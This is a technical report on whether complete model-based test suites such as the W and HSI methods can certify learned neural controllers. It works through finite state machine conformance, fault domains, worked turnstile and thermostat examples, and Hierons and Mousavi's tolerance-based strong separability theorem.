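# Whether complete model-based test suites can certify learned controllers

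## Controllers as state machines, and what passing a test can show

A complete test suite is a finite set of tests for a black-box system, which a tester can observe only through its inputs and outputs. If the system belongs to a class fixed in advance and passes every test, it meets its specification on every input sequence, including the infinitely many untested ones. In the 1970s, Chow and Vasilevskii independently found a general way to build such suites, called the W-method. Researchers are still extending it. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends it to non-deterministic and weighted automata.

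A learned controller gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules written by an engineer. It might steer a car or keep a robot upright. It is now usually a neural network, and reinforcement learning researchers call it a policy. Engineers mostly test such controllers by running them many times and counting the failures. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that empirical testing alone cannot rule out failures that arise only under rare conditions. A finite set of tests that could rule them out would be very useful.

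The classical suites compare outputs for equality, but two measurements of a speed or a temperature are hardly ever equal. This was the first obstacle to using the suites on learned controllers until *Complete FSM testing using strong separability* (Hierons and Mousavi, 2026) proved that a suite can be complete when outputs need only match within a tolerance. The paper, which appeared at the refereed conference FoSSaCS in April 2026, deals with cyber-physical systems, meaning computers coupled to physical processes. Its one worked example is a thermostat, and it does not discuss neural networks.

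Applying the result to learned controllers is therefore an extrapolation, and perhaps nobody has tried it. Five arXiv searches found no example of a complete suite with tolerances being run on a neural controller, though someone may have published one elsewhere. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (2021) covers a fairly similar case, an autonomous train controller. The controller's inputs include real numbers such as the train's position, but its outputs are discrete (accelerate, coast, brake), so the tests need no tolerances.

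### Machines, specifications and conformance

The theory treats both the specification and the system under test as finite state machines. A finite state machine (FSM), also called a Mealy machine, is a tuple (S, s₀, X, Y, δ, λ), where

- S is a finite set of states, and s₀ is the initial state;
- X is a finite set of inputs, and Y is a set of outputs;
- δ, the transition function, takes a state and an input and gives the next state;
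- λ, the output function, takes a state and an input and gives an output.

A sequence of inputs produces a sequence of outputs of the same length, but the tester cannot see which states the machine passes through.

Hierons and Mousavi's thermostat has two states, Off and On, and two inputs, *read* and *switch*. In Off, *read* gives 19 (degrees Celsius), while *switch* gives "on" and moves the machine to On. In On, *read* gives 20, while *switch* gives "off" and moves the machine back to Off. This FSM describes the heater and the room's temperature together. In control engineering, the plant is the physical system that a controller acts on, and the closed loop is the controller and plant together. An FSM can represent either the controller alone or the closed loop, and it matters a good deal which one the tester means.

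The specification is the FSM that defines correct behaviour, and it has n states. In the classical sense, the system under test conforms to the specification if the two produce the same outputs for every input sequence. With a tolerance t, each output only has to be within distance t of the specified output at the same step. At a tolerance of 0.5 degrees, a thermostat that reads 19.5 in Off and 20.5 in On still conforms. A thermostat that outputs "off" where the specification has "on" does not conform at any tolerance, because Hierons and Mousavi set the distance between those two outputs at infinity.

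A fault domain is the class of systems to which the tester assumes the system under test belongs, usually all FSMs with at most m states. A test suite is m-complete if every conforming FSM with at most m states passes all its tests and every non-conforming one fails at least one.

### Why every guarantee needs a fault domain

A finite test suite cannot establish conformance without an assumption such as "at most m states". Take any finite suite, and let N be the number of inputs in its longest test. A system that follows the specification for the first N inputs and gives a wrong output on the next one passes every test but does not conform. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) begins from this argument, and *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) restates the conclusion that for any finite suite there is a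 non-equivalent machine that passes it. The faulty system can be built from N + 1 copies of the specification, chained together to count the inputs. It is therefore itself an FSM, though a large one, and a cap on the number of states is one way to exclude it.

The thermostat example shows the same thing and is small enough to check by hand. For systems with at most two states, and at a tolerance of 0.5 degrees, Hierons and Mousavi derive a complete suite of three tests: *read, switch*; *switch, read, switch*; and *switch, switch, switch*. Their paper also describes a faulty thermostat with four states. Its readings stay within half a degree of the specified ones until the heater has gone on, off and on again, when it reads 21 instead of 20. Exposing the fault takes four inputs, three switches and a read, but no test in the suite has more than three, so the faulty thermostat passes all of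 them. This is consistent with the suite's theorem, which covers only systems with no more states than the tester assumed.

When the outputs form a finite set, there are only finitely many FSMs with at most m states, so we can build an m-complete suite by including, for each non-conforming machine, a test that it fails. This argument doesn't work for real-valued outputs, because a thermostat can then be wrong in infinitely many ways. This is one reason the tolerance result needed its own proof.

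### What a learned controller carries from step to step

We need to define a neural controller's states before we can ask whether it has at most m of them. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives a suitable definition, in which the state is everything that depends on past experience and that the policy retains for future decisions. The paper writes a policy as a function that takes the previous state and the latest record of experience, and returns a new state and the numbers from which the policy picks an action. This function combines the earlier δ and λ, with vectors in place of named states. Trained weights that stay fixed are part of the function, so they don't count as state.

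*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) defines a memoryless policy as one that acts only on the current input. Such a policy has exactly one state, so if its possible inputs were few, a tester could finish by trying each of them once. However, a memoryless policy could not imitate the thermostat's FSM, where the right answer to *switch* alternates between "on" and "off".

Some policies act on a fixed window of recent inputs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, calls this frame stacking when the inputs are images. The state is then every input in the window except the latest, and the number of possible states grows exponentially with the window's length. Wang and colleagues gave one of their comparison policies a window of 40 records. Even if each record could take only two values, the 39 earlier records could form 2³⁹ combinations, or about 550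 billion.

A recurrent policy carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next, and this vector is its state in the FSM sense. In theory the numbers are real and the states form a continuum, but a computer stores them in a fixed number of bits, so a recurrent policy with fixed weights and no randomness is an FSM. The limit this puts on the number of states is too large to be very helpful. The policy that Wang and colleagues propose, a network with a bounded memory that it rewrites as it goes, keeps 249,868 bytes between decisions. That is almost two million bits, and the number of patterns they can form has some 600,000 digits. Many of those patterns may never occur, or may make no difference to later outputs, but choosing a smaller m on those grounds requires an argument. A policy that stores its full history lacks even this bound. Wang and colleagues put its memory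 at about 5 gigabytes, and still growing, after a day of control at ten decisions a second.

Other policies sample their actions, computing a probability for each possible action and then drawing one at random. The state is whatever memory the policy has, but λ no longer gives a single output. If a pseudo-random generator supplies the randomness, its contents are also part of the state. Often the sampling is only needed for training. According to *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026), policy-gradient methods require random actions for exploration, but choosing actions deterministically afterwards can improve performance. In one comparison, policies for the G1 humanoid robot had an average return (total reward) of under 20 during training and above 32 when evaluated without the random draws.

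Finally, a controller may keep changing its weights in use. One can treat it as becoming a different machine in the middle of the test, or count the weights as part of its state. In the second case, a tester who resets the controller must also restore its weights, and m becomes enormous. The policies of Wang and colleagues also adapt to new tasks, but their weights stay frozen and anything they learn is stored in the memory, so each policy remains a single machine throughout.

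### What the completeness proof assumes

The proofs behind complete test suites rest on assumptions that the literature states with slight variations. For the tolerance result and its classical relatives they come to six:

1. The set of inputs is finite.
2. The system under test behaves like an FSM with at most m states.
3. The system is deterministic: the same state and input always give the same output and next state.
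4. The tester can reliably reset the system to its initial state before each test.
5. The system does not change during testing.
6. The specification is complete, in that it gives an output and a next state for every input in every state, and for any two of its states some input sequence tells them apart. With a tolerance, the outputs have to differ by a wide enough margin.

Some of these assumptions, which later sections examine against neural controllers, can be relaxed. In the survey chapter *Conformance Testing*, Gargantini treats an unchanging system and a complete specification with distinguishable states as requirements of every method, but the reset as a convenience. Testers can work without a reset, though this sometimes makes the tests exponentially long. In *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines*, Huang and Peleska (2026) allow infinitely many inputs instead of a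 finite set, but they require the tester to know a finite list of all the branching conditions and output formulas that could describe the system.

The bound on the number of states looks to me like the hardest assumption to justify, and Vaandrager and Melse come close to saying so.

They find the interest in m-complete suites "somewhat surprising", since a tester who sees only inputs and outputs has no sensible way to keep m small, and each additional true-or-false variable in a program can double its number of states. Testing cannot establish the bound either, because a large machine that has not yet deviated looks exactly like a small one. The bound has to come from knowledge of the system's internals, and Huang and Peleska suggest static analysis of the code as one source. A generous bound requires many more tests. Gargantini describes a faulty machine with K extra states in a row, where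 only one input leads from each state to the next, as in a combination lock. With p possible inputs, a tester has to try all p^(K+1) combinations to be sure of finding the fault, which is a million for ten inputs and five extra states.

If one of the assumptions is false, a failed test still shows that the system produced an output the specification forbids, provided the system started in its initial state. But passing every test no longer shows that the system behaves correctly on all the sequences that nobody ran.

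### Three claims that "certify" can make

Certifying a controller can mean showing that it conforms to a model, showing that the closed loop is safe, or approving the controller for use. A complete test suite directly addresses only conformance, and a system that conforms to a dangerous specification is dangerous.

Conformance can still guarantee other properties. Huang and Peleska note that two models with the same input-output behaviour satisfy the same requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time. Engineers can therefore check a requirement on the specification and know that a conforming system meets it too. This step needs more care when conformance allows a tolerance. The specified thermostat never reads above 20 degrees, but the conforming one described earlier reads 20.5.

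Whether the closed loop is safe depends on both the controller and the plant. Marzari and colleagues use "certify" for proofs that a trained policy has a desired property, and they separate properties of a single decision from properties of a whole run. Their example is a robot that navigates with a laser scanner. One can prove that the policy never chooses "forward" with an obstacle directly ahead, even when the sensor readings are slightly off. It is harder to prove that no run from any permitted starting point ends in a collision, because small errors can compound over many steps. A conformance test of the controller alone does not establish that every run is safe. Either the specification has to describe the closed loop, or a separate proof has to show that every controller within tolerance of the specification keeps the plant safe.

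Approval is a decision by an authority, such as a regulator, to let a system into service. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop of researchers and industry practitioners, lists adequate evidence of correctness and safety "for certification purposes" among the challenges of verifying autonomous systems. A passed test suite might form part of that evidence, but its weight would depend on the authority's rules.

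## How the Harmonized State Identifiers method builds a complete test suite

Hierons and Mousavi obtained their tolerance result by adapting the Harmonized State Identifiers (HSI) method. HSI is easiest to learn in its original form, which compares outputs for equality. The tester needs the specification and a value for k, the number of extra states that the system under test may have, so that m = n + k. The method uses these to produce a finite list of input sequences before testing begins.

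The test suite has to catch what Hierons and Mousavi call output faults, where a transition gives the wrong output, and state-transfer faults, where a transition leads to the wrong state. If only outputs could be wrong, the tester could take every transition of the specification once and check the output. Most of the HSI method is for catching state-transfer faults, which are harder to detect because the tester cannot see the state and the first wrong output may come much later.

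### The four steps

Simão, Petrenko and Yevtushenko (2009), in *Generating Reduced Tests for FSMs with Extra States*, describe a scheme that HSI shares with several related methods: reach every state, continue with every short input sequence, then find out which state the system is in. In HSI it works like this:

1. Find a state cover V, a set of n input sequences that between them reach every state of the specification. A breadth-first search from the initial state will do. The initial state itself needs no inputs, so V contains the empty sequence, ε.
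2. For each pair of specification states, find an input sequence that produces different outputs from the two. The identifier of a state s, written W(s), collects the sequences chosen for all the pairs that include s.
3. Form every test v.x.w, where v comes from V, x is any sequence of at most k + 1 inputs, and w comes from the identifier of the state that the specification reaches after v.x.
4. Drop every test that is a prefix of another, meaning that the other test begins with it. Running the longer test runs the shorter one too.

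In step 2, the search can start with the pairs of states that a single input separates and work backwards. If an input takes a new pair to a pair with a known separating sequence, that input followed by that sequence separates the new pair. The search is fast even for large specifications.

Identifiers built this way are harmonized, meaning that the identifiers of any two states share a sequence that distinguishes those states. Without this property, the tests might apply one sequence after reaching s and a different one after reaching s′. Testers could not then tell from the outputs whether the system had been in two different states or in the same state twice.

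### A turnstile with three tests

One of Vaandrager and Melse's examples is a turnstile with two states and two inputs, inserting a coin (c) and pushing the bar (p).

| State | Coin (c) | Push (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | no response; moves to Unlocked | "locked"; stays in Locked |
| Unlocked | no response; stays in Unlocked | "free"; moves to Locked |

The turnstile starts in Locked, so ε reaches that state and *c* reaches the other, which gives V = {ε, *c*}. A push distinguishes the two states because it produces "locked" in one and "free" in the other, so both identifiers are {*p*}.

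If the tester assumes no extra states, then k = 0 and x is either empty or a single input. Step 3 gives the tests *p*, *cp* and *pp* from ε, and *cp*, *ccp* and *cpp* from *c*. Step 4 removes *p*, a prefix of *pp*, and *cp*, a prefix of *cpp*. The remaining tests are *pp*, *ccp* and *cpp*.

As an example of a wrong output, take a turnstile that responds "locked" when a customer has paid and pushes the bar. The test *ccp* catches this at its third input, where the specification has "free". For state-transfer faults, each of the three tests catches one that the other two miss:

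| Test | Specified outputs | Fault that only this test catches |
|---|---|---|
| *pp* | "locked", "locked" | pushing the locked bar unlocks it |
| *ccp* | none, none, "free" | a second coin locks the turnstile again |
| *cpp* | none, "free", "locked" | the turnstile stays unlocked after someone has passed |

So none of the three tests is redundant. The table also shows why covering every transition is not enough. The single test *ccpp* takes all four transitions of the specification, but a faulty turnstile that unlocks when someone pushes the locked bar still passes, because the fault occurs on the last input and no later input reveals the wrong state.

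The assumption k = 0 matters here as well. Suppose a turnstile works normally except that a third coin in a row locks it. It needs three states, because it has to remember whether one or two coins have gone in, and it passes all three tests. With k = 1, the sequence x can have two inputs and the suite grows to six tests: *pcp*, *ppp*, *cccp*, *ccpp*, *cpcp* and *cppp*. The test *cccp* exposes the fault.

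### Why passing the suite proves conformance

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a system with at most m states passes every test but does not conform. We can then count its states and find more than m.

Any two different sequences v and v′ from V lead the specification to different states, s and s′, whose identifiers share a sequence w that separates them. The suite contains both v.w and v′.w (with x empty), and the system passes both. So it responds to w after v as s would and after v′ as s′ would, and these responses differ. A deterministic system cannot respond to w in two ways from the same state, so v and v′ must lead it to different states. Since V has n sequences, the system has at least n states.

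The same reasoning covers longer sequences. If two sequences of the form v.x, with x no longer than k + 1, lead the specification to different states, then they lead the system to different states too. This report calls this the separation property, and Simão and colleagues prove a version of it as a separate lemma.

Since the system does not conform, some input sequence makes it produce a wrong output. Because V contains ε, we can write that sequence as v followed by g, where v is in V and g ends with the input that triggers the wrong output. Choose v and g so that g is as short as possible. The suite tries every sequence of up to k + 1 inputs after every v in V, and the system passed the suite, so g has at least k + 2 inputs.

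Follow the system through the first k + 1 inputs of g. It visits a state after each one, and each of these k + 1 states turns out to be new:

- Suppose that one of them were also the state that the system reaches after some v′ in V. By the separation property, the specification would be in one and the same state at both points as well. The rest of g would then lead to the same wrong output if it followed v′. But the rest of g is shorter than g, and g was the shortest.
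- Suppose that the system were in the same state at two points along g. Again the specification would be too. Cutting out the inputs between the two points would leave a shorter sequence that still ends in the wrong output, which is impossible for the same reason.

The system therefore has at least m + 1 states, since it has the n states that V reaches and k + 1 more. This contradicts the assumption that it has at most m, so a system that passes every test must conform. Conversely, a conforming system passes every test because it gives the specified outputs on every sequence.

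For example, the shortest failure of the turnstile that locks at the third coin is *c* followed by *ccp*. The sequences in V take the turnstile to two states, and the next coin takes it to a third, one more than k = 0 permits. As the proof implies, the turnstile has too many states, so the tester was wrong to assume k = 0.

The argument needs exact outputs only for the separation property. If the system's response to w matches s in one test and s′ in another, and s and s′ specify different responses, then the system must have been in different states in the two tests. With a tolerance of half a degree, this no longer follows, because a single state that reads 19.5 is an acceptable match for both 19 and 20. The next section describes the repair. The rest of the count requires only that a deterministic system behaves the same way whenever it is in the same state.

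### How many tests there are

A state in a specification with n states needs at most n − 1 sequences in its identifier, one for each other state. If |X| is the number of inputs, the suite therefore has at most

n × (n − 1) × (1 + |X| + |X|² + … + |X|^(k+1))

tests, before step 4 removes any. For ten states, ten inputs and k = 2 this comes to 10 × 9 × 1,111 = 99,990, or about 100,000. For k = 10 it is about 10¹³. At one test per second, the smaller suite would take 28 hours and the larger one more than 300,000 years.

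These figures are upper bounds, and good identifiers reduce them. If one sequence distinguishes all ten states, as a push distinguishes the turnstile's states, the bound for k = 2 falls from about 100,000 to about 11,000. But good identifiers don't reduce the exponent. A tester has to try every sequence of k + 1 inputs, for the reason Gargantini's combination lock illustrates, and Simão and colleagues point out that any m-complete suite has to do so in every state of the specification. For ten states, ten inputs and k = 10, that is 10¹² combinations of a state and a sequence, whatever the method.

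Assuming more about the system can make the test suite smaller, though someone has to justify each added assumption. Kruger, Junges and Rot, in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024), use a definition of completeness that makes it easy to add conditions to the class of systems. Vaandrager and Melse report that plausible extra assumptions of this type allow significantly smaller suites.

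### From thought experiments to HSI and its successors

The field's founders knew about this exponential growth. In 1956 Edward Moore described "gedanken-experiments" on machines whose internals the experimenter cannot see. According to Vaandrager and Melse, Moore was not looking for practical methods and knew how quickly the number of tests would grow. Hennie noted the same growth when he gave a test generation algorithm in 1964, and added that testing for extra states would remain impractical without further work.

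Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 partly solved the problem with the W-method, which keeps the size of the suite polynomial in the size of the specification for fixed k, though it still grows exponentially with k. The method uses a single characterization set, whose sequences together separate every pair of states, and applies the whole set after every v.x. In the notation of Kocsis and colleagues, the suite is C·Σ^(≤k+1)·W, where C is the state cover, Σ is the set of inputs and W is the characterization set.

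Applying the whole characterization set every time is wasteful, since a few of its sequences are often enough to recognize a given state. The Wp-method, which Fujiwara and colleagues introduced in 1991, applies the whole set after the shorter sequences but only the relevant state's identifier after the longest ones. HSI uses identifiers after all sequences, which is possible because the identifiers are harmonized. The usual reference for HSI is a 1994 paper by Luo, Petrenko and von Bochmann, although Vaandrager and Melse also credit slightly earlier work by Petrenko and Yevtushenko.

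Newer methods save tests in other ways. The H-method (2005) picks a separating sequence for each pair of tests as the suite grows, rather than fixing its identifiers in advance, and reuses what is already in the suite. The SPY-method, which Simão and colleagues introduced in 2009, reduces the repetition that makes up much of a suite. To try ten continuations of one test, the tester has to reset the system and replay the opening inputs ten times. If several tests provably lead to the same state, SPY can spread the continuations among them and replay less.

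Endo and Simao (2012), in *An Experimental Study on Test Suite Characteristics, Cost, and Effectiveness*, measured how much these ideas shorten test suites. They generated thousands of random machines with up to 30 states and built suites for k = 0. They defined length as the total number of inputs, counting each reset as one input. The last column below gives median lengths over 3,200 machines.

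| Method | How it checks which state the system is in | Length relative to W |
|---|---|---|
| W | the whole characterization set, every time | 100% |
| Wp | the whole set after shorter sequences, identifiers after the longest | not measured |
| HSI | harmonized identifiers, every time | 70% |
| SPY | harmonized identifiers, with continuations spread over several tests | 53% |
| H | a sequence chosen for each pair as the suite grows | 48% |

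They also measured the P-method, which extends a suite the tester already has and can start from an empty one. It did best, at 44%. Individual machines can differ a good deal from these medians. For a five-state example in the same report, the W suite has length 64, the HSI suite 62, and the H suite 42. Endo and Simao acknowledge that random machines may also be unlike the ones engineers write.

The comparison might change with extra states, because SPY then has more repetition to remove. Simão and colleagues compared SPY with HSI on 5,520 random machines, for k from 0 to 3. SPY's suites were up to 40% shorter on average, and the reduction grew with the size of the specification and the number of extra states.

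For a controller attached to a physical plant, the number of resets may matter more than the number of inputs, because putting a robot back in its starting position can take far longer than sending it one more command. HSI tends to produce many short tests, whereas SPY, H and P produce fewer and somewhat longer ones. However, HSI and Wp also guarantee fault detection for a wider class of systems than those with at most m states, which H and SPY do not. This difference matters for neural controllers because of their memory.

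Each method and variant relies on its own completeness proof, and such proofs are easy to get subtly wrong. In *An Approach for the Verification and Synthesis of Complete Test Generation Algorithms*, Sachtleben checked the proofs for W, Wp, HSI, H, SPY and SPYH (a later combination of SPY and H) using Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The formalization has 36,600 lines, with 329 definitions and 856 lemmas. Isabelle can also translate the verified definitions into working programs, so a tester can generate a suite without relying on a hand-written implementation. The theorems concern machines with exactly equal behaviour, so they don't cover the version with tolerances.

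### Faults outside the fault domain

A complete suite guarantees nothing about a system with more than m states, but it may still catch many of that system's faults. Endo and Simao tested this on their random machines. They gave each specification one extra state, then made one further change to an output, a transition's destination or the initial state. They discarded the altered machines that still behaved correctly and ran suites that were complete only for k = 0 on the rest. On average, the methods caught between 92.9% (HSI) and 94.2% (SPY) of the faulty machines, and suites with longer tests generally did better. However, these machines exceeded the limit of m states by only one, the smallest possible violation of the assumption.

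Hübner, Huang and Peleska (2015), in *Experimental Evaluation of a Novel Equivalence Class Partition Testing Strategy*, used programs instead of random machines, and compared complete suites with random testing. They chose two safety-critical controllers:

- The ceiling speed monitor of the European Train Control System compares a train's estimated speed with the maximum allowed. As the excess grows, it displays a warning, then applies the service brakes, then the emergency brakes.
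- An airbag controller reads two acceleration sensors in repeated cycles. It fires the airbag only after three consecutive cycles in which the sensors agree to within 5% and show an acceleration above a threshold. If the sensors keep disagreeing, it reports a defect.

The inputs to both are real numbers, with too many possible values to test them all. Hübner and colleagues divided the inputs into finitely many classes, with the model behaving the same way for every value in a class. They then applied the W-method (not HSI) to the classes, with no extra states. Both the number of states and the fineness of the classes limit the fault domain. For example, the domain excludes a program that misbehaves only for a narrow range of speeds inside one class.

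Hübner and colleagues wrote a correct Java program for each controller, 148 lines for the speed monitor and 70 for the airbag controller. They then used a tool called μJava to produce altered versions, known as mutants, each with one small change, such as a replaced comparison operator or a deleted statement. After they removed by hand the mutants that still behaved correctly, 351 remained for the speed monitor and 199 for the airbag controller.

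Each mutant was tested with three types of suite. The first used a fixed value from each input class, and the second drew a new random value from the class each time. The third, plain random testing, ignored the classes but had the same number of tests with the same lengths, so that no method had the advantage of running more. The table gives the percentage of mutants that each type of suite caught.

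| Controller and input classes | Tests | Complete suite, fixed values | Complete suite, random values | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed monitor, coarsest classes | 21 | 62% | 76% | 34% |
| Speed monitor, split by the model's conditions | 186 | 87% | 88% | 63% |
| Speed monitor, split by conditions and boundary values | 610 | 93% | 100% | 80% |
| Airbag, coarsest classes | 368 | 89% | 96% | 66% |
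| Airbag, split by conditions and boundary values | 3,248 | 99% | 100% | 68% |

The complete suites beat random testing in every comparison, but by very different margins. Random testing did fairly well on the speed monitor, where 3,002 tests caught 92% of the mutants. Any operating mode of the monitor is at most two steps from any other, and random speeds often trigger the transitions. For the airbag controller, increasing the number of random tests from 368 to 3,816 raised the score only from 66% to 68%. The remaining faults show up only after several consecutive cycles of specific readings, which random inputs hardly ever produce. Using a model to work out which states to visit is worthwhile in cases like this.

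These percentages are not detection rates for faults outside the fault domain. A complete suite catches every fault inside its domain, so the mutants that escaped must have been outside it. That means at least 38% of the speed monitor's mutants were outside the domain for the coarsest classes, and at least 7% for the finest. But nobody counted how many of the detected mutants were also outside. Vaandrager and Melse, discussing a later version of the experiment, suggest checking how many of the detected faults come from machines with more than m states.

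These faults were changed operators in short programs, which are mistakes a human programmer could plausibly make. Hübner and colleagues report similar results for changes to the model and for pairs of changes. Neural networks fail for other reasons, such as gaps in their training data, so there is little basis for expecting the same percentages from a learned controller. Drawing random values from each class also does not help with a fault that appears only after a longer path through the states than any in the specification. For such faults, Hübner and colleagues propose adding a random sequence of inputs to the end of every test. This adds little effort, because a reset takes more effort than a few extra inputs in most tests of embedded systems, but it does not guarantee that the tests will find the fault.

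## Outputs that need only match within a tolerance

A controller's torque or steering angle can be acceptable without exactly matching the specified value, and instruments add measurement errors. In a February 2025 preprint, Hierons and Mousavi note that the tester of an autonomous system may see only the physical effects of the controller's outputs, measured imprecisely by radar or lidar (a laser distance sensor).

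Hierons and Mousavi therefore replace equality with a similarity relation, written ∼. They usually define it with a metric μ, which gives the distance between any two outputs, and a tolerance t:

y ∼ y′ if μ(y, y′) ≤ t.

Conformance, as before, requires similar outputs at every step of every input sequence.

This definition compares outputs one step at a time, so errors do not add up. With a tolerance of 0.5 degrees, a thermostat that is off by 0.4 degrees at each of a hundred steps conforms, but one that is off by 0.6 degrees once does not. The step-by-step comparison also makes no allowance for outputs that come early or late, a problem discussed in the section on continuous time.

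Kocsis and colleagues extend the classical theory but still require outputs to match exactly. Huang and Peleska do the same, and they allow real-valued outputs only from a finite list of formulas. If the list contains 2x but not 2x + 0.01, a system that computes 2x + 0.01 is outside their fault domain. Hierons and Mousavi do not need such a list.

### Why closeness is harder to work with than equality

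Equality is transitive, meaning that if a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c, but closeness within a tolerance is not. At a tolerance of 0.5, 19 is similar to 19.5 and 19.5 is similar to 20, but 19 is not similar to 20. A different definition of similarity would not solve this, because any transitive relation that counts all numbers within t of each other as similar must count all numbers as similar, since a chain of small steps connects any two.

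Rounding all outputs to whole degrees before using the classical method restores transitivity but enforces a different requirement. Suppose the specified reading is 19.4, which rounds to 19. A system that reads 19.6 fails because its output rounds to 20, although it is only 0.2 degrees off, while a system that reads 18.6 passes despite being 0.8 degrees off.

Losing transitivity breaks the separation property, which the HSI proof depends on. When one response is acceptable for two specification states, the tester may count two system states where there is only one.

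### Apartness, and the property that goes missing

Vaandrager, in *A New Perspective on Conformance Testing Based on Apartness*, derives the completeness of the W, Wp and HSI methods from a single relation between states, and Hierons and Mousavi took this as their starting point. Apartness is a form of inequality from constructive mathematics. A relation is an apartness relation if it meets three conditions:

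- nothing is apart from itself;
- if x is apart from y, then y is apart from x;
- if x is apart from y, then any third thing z is apart from x, from y, or from both.

The last condition, co-transitivity, lets a tester identify a state by elimination. If an input sequence w produces different outputs from the specification states s and s′, then running w on a system in an unknown state always rules out at least one of s and s′, because the response can equal at most one of the two specified outputs. After enough such runs, at most one candidate is left.

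With a tolerance t, it is natural to say that w separates s and s′ if the two specified responses differ by more than t at some step. This relation meets the first two conditions but not co-transitivity. The thermostat's readings of 19 and 20 differ by more than 0.5, so *read* separates Off from On. But if the system reads 19.5, the run rules out neither state, because 19.5 is within 0.5 of both readings.

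Vaandrager's proof also depends on an observation tree, a record of all the tests run so far and their outputs, which has to fit both the specification and the system. With a tolerance, a correct system can produce outputs that the specification never does, and then no single tree fits both. Hierons and Mousavi instead count the system's states directly, without using a tree. They suggest that a proof may still be possible using trees that are similar but not identical.

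### Strong separability and the 2t rule

Strong separation is a stricter replacement for apartness. An input sequence w *strongly separates* two specification states s and s′ if no state of any FSM with the same inputs and outputs gives a response to w that is similar to both specified responses. The definition covers every such FSM because the tester does not know which one the system is. Running w therefore rules out s or s′ whatever state the system is in, which co-transitivity guaranteed for apartness.

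For a metric and a tolerance, Hierons and Mousavi give a simple rule. A single input strongly separates two states if and only if the specified outputs y and y′ satisfy

μ(y, y′) > 2t.

The "if" half follows from the triangle inequality. If some output z is within t of both y and y′, then μ(y, y′) ≤ μ(y, z) + μ(z, y′) ≤ 2t. So when y and y′ are more than 2t apart, no such z exists, and no system state can pass for both.

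For the "only if" half, suppose y and y′ are at most 2t apart. We need an output within t of both. If the outputs are real numbers, the midpoint (y + y′)/2 is one. A system state that outputs the midpoint passes for both specification states, so the input does not strongly separate them.

Hierons and Mousavi say that the whole rule follows immediately from the triangle inequality, but the triangle inequality does not guarantee a midpoint, and there may be none if the possible outputs have gaps. For example, suppose a thermostat displays only whole degrees and the tolerance is still 0.5. The readings 19 and 20 are exactly 2t apart, so by the rule *read* should not strongly separate them. But it does, because no whole number is within half a degree of both.

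The "only if" half therefore needs an extra condition, that for any two outputs at most 2t apart, some possible output lies within t of both. Real numbers and vectors of real numbers, with the usual distances, meet this condition. The completeness result holds even when the condition fails, because it needs only the "if" half, which guarantees that every input the rule accepts is usable. A tester who follows the rule may then reject some usable inputs.

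The rule extends to longer sequences. With real-valued outputs, a sequence strongly separates two states exactly when their specified outputs differ by more than 2t in at least one step. If the outputs never differ by that much, a machine could output the midpoint at every step and stay within tolerance of both states. Small differences do not accumulate, so two states whose outputs differ by 1.5t at each of a thousand steps are still not strongly separated.

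### One thermostat, two test suites

At a tolerance t of 0.5 degrees, the thermostat's readings of 19 in Off and 20 in On differ by exactly 2t. Strong separation requires a difference of more than 2t, so *read* (r) does not strongly separate the states. *Switch* (s) does, because its outputs "on" and "off" are infinitely far apart.

Hierons and Mousavi give the example of a faulty thermostat, Implementation1, which has two states and reads 19.5 in both. The first *switch* correctly gives "on" and moves it to On. The next *switch* gives "off" but leaves it in On, so every later *switch* also gives "off". This is a state-transfer fault in a system with no extra states, so a complete suite for k = 0 has to catch it.

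The state cover is {ε, s}, and for k = 0 the middle part of each test is ε, r or s. With *switch* as the identifier, the method produces the three tests given earlier, {r.s, s.r.s, s.s.s}. A tester using the ordinary HSI method could also choose *read*, because it separates the states in the ordinary sense. The tests would then be {r.r, s.r.r, s.s.r}. The table shows Implementation1's results on both test sets.

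| Identifier | Test | Specified outputs | Outputs of Implementation1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *switch* | r.s | 19, on | 19.5, on | pass |
| *switch* | s.r.s | on, 20, off | on, 19.5, off | pass |
| *switch* | s.s.s | on, off, on | on, off, off | **fail** |
| *read* | r.r | 19, 19 | 19.5, 19.5 | pass |
| *read* | s.r.r | on, 20, 20 | on, 19.5, 19.5 | pass |
| *read* | s.s.r | on, off, 19 | on, off, 19.5 | pass |

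Both suites have three tests and eight inputs in total, so the complete one is no larger. The test s.s.r triggers the fault, since after two switches the specification is back in Off while Implementation1 is still in On. But the test passes because the final reading of 19.5 is within the tolerance of 19. With *read* as the identifier, the W and Wp methods produce the same suite, so they miss the fault too.

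The second suite does not guarantee conformance even at a larger tolerance, because Implementation1 passes it but outputs "off" where the specification has "on", which is wrong at every tolerance. A small ambiguity in identifying states can hide an error of any size elsewhere.

The four-state thermostat described earlier has two extra states, so the tester needs k = 2 to catch it. The suite for this specification has 3 × 2^k tests, or six for k = 1 and twelve for k = 2. The six tests still miss the fault, but one of the twelve, s.s.s.r.s, exposes it at the fourth input.

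### The theorem and its proof

Hierons and Mousavi's theorem assumes that the specification has n states, every two of them strongly separable, and that the system under test is a deterministic FSM with at most n + k states. The system then conforms if and only if it passes every test in the HSI suite for k extra states, built using only strongly separating sequences in the identifiers.

The conference paper omits the proofs, but the preprint by Hierons and Mousavi gives them in full. Hierons and Mousavi first repair the separation property. For a specification state s and a sequence w, they define a "ball" as the set of system states whose response to w is similar to that of s. In the conforming thermostat that reads 19.5 and 20.5, if w is *read*, the ball around Off contains one state and the ball around On contains both, so the balls overlap. If w is *switch*, each ball contains one state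 and they do not overlap.

Strong separation guarantees this in general, because a state in both balls would give a response to w similar to both specified ones, and the definition rules that out. So if the system's response to w is similar to the one specified for s after one input sequence, and to the one specified for s′ after another, the two sequences have led it to different states.

The rest of the proof is the classical state-counting argument, except that an output now counts as wrong if it is more than t from the specified one. If a failing input sequence reaches the same pair of system and specification states twice before the failure, removing the inputs between those visits preserves the failure, because any later deviation stays the same size.

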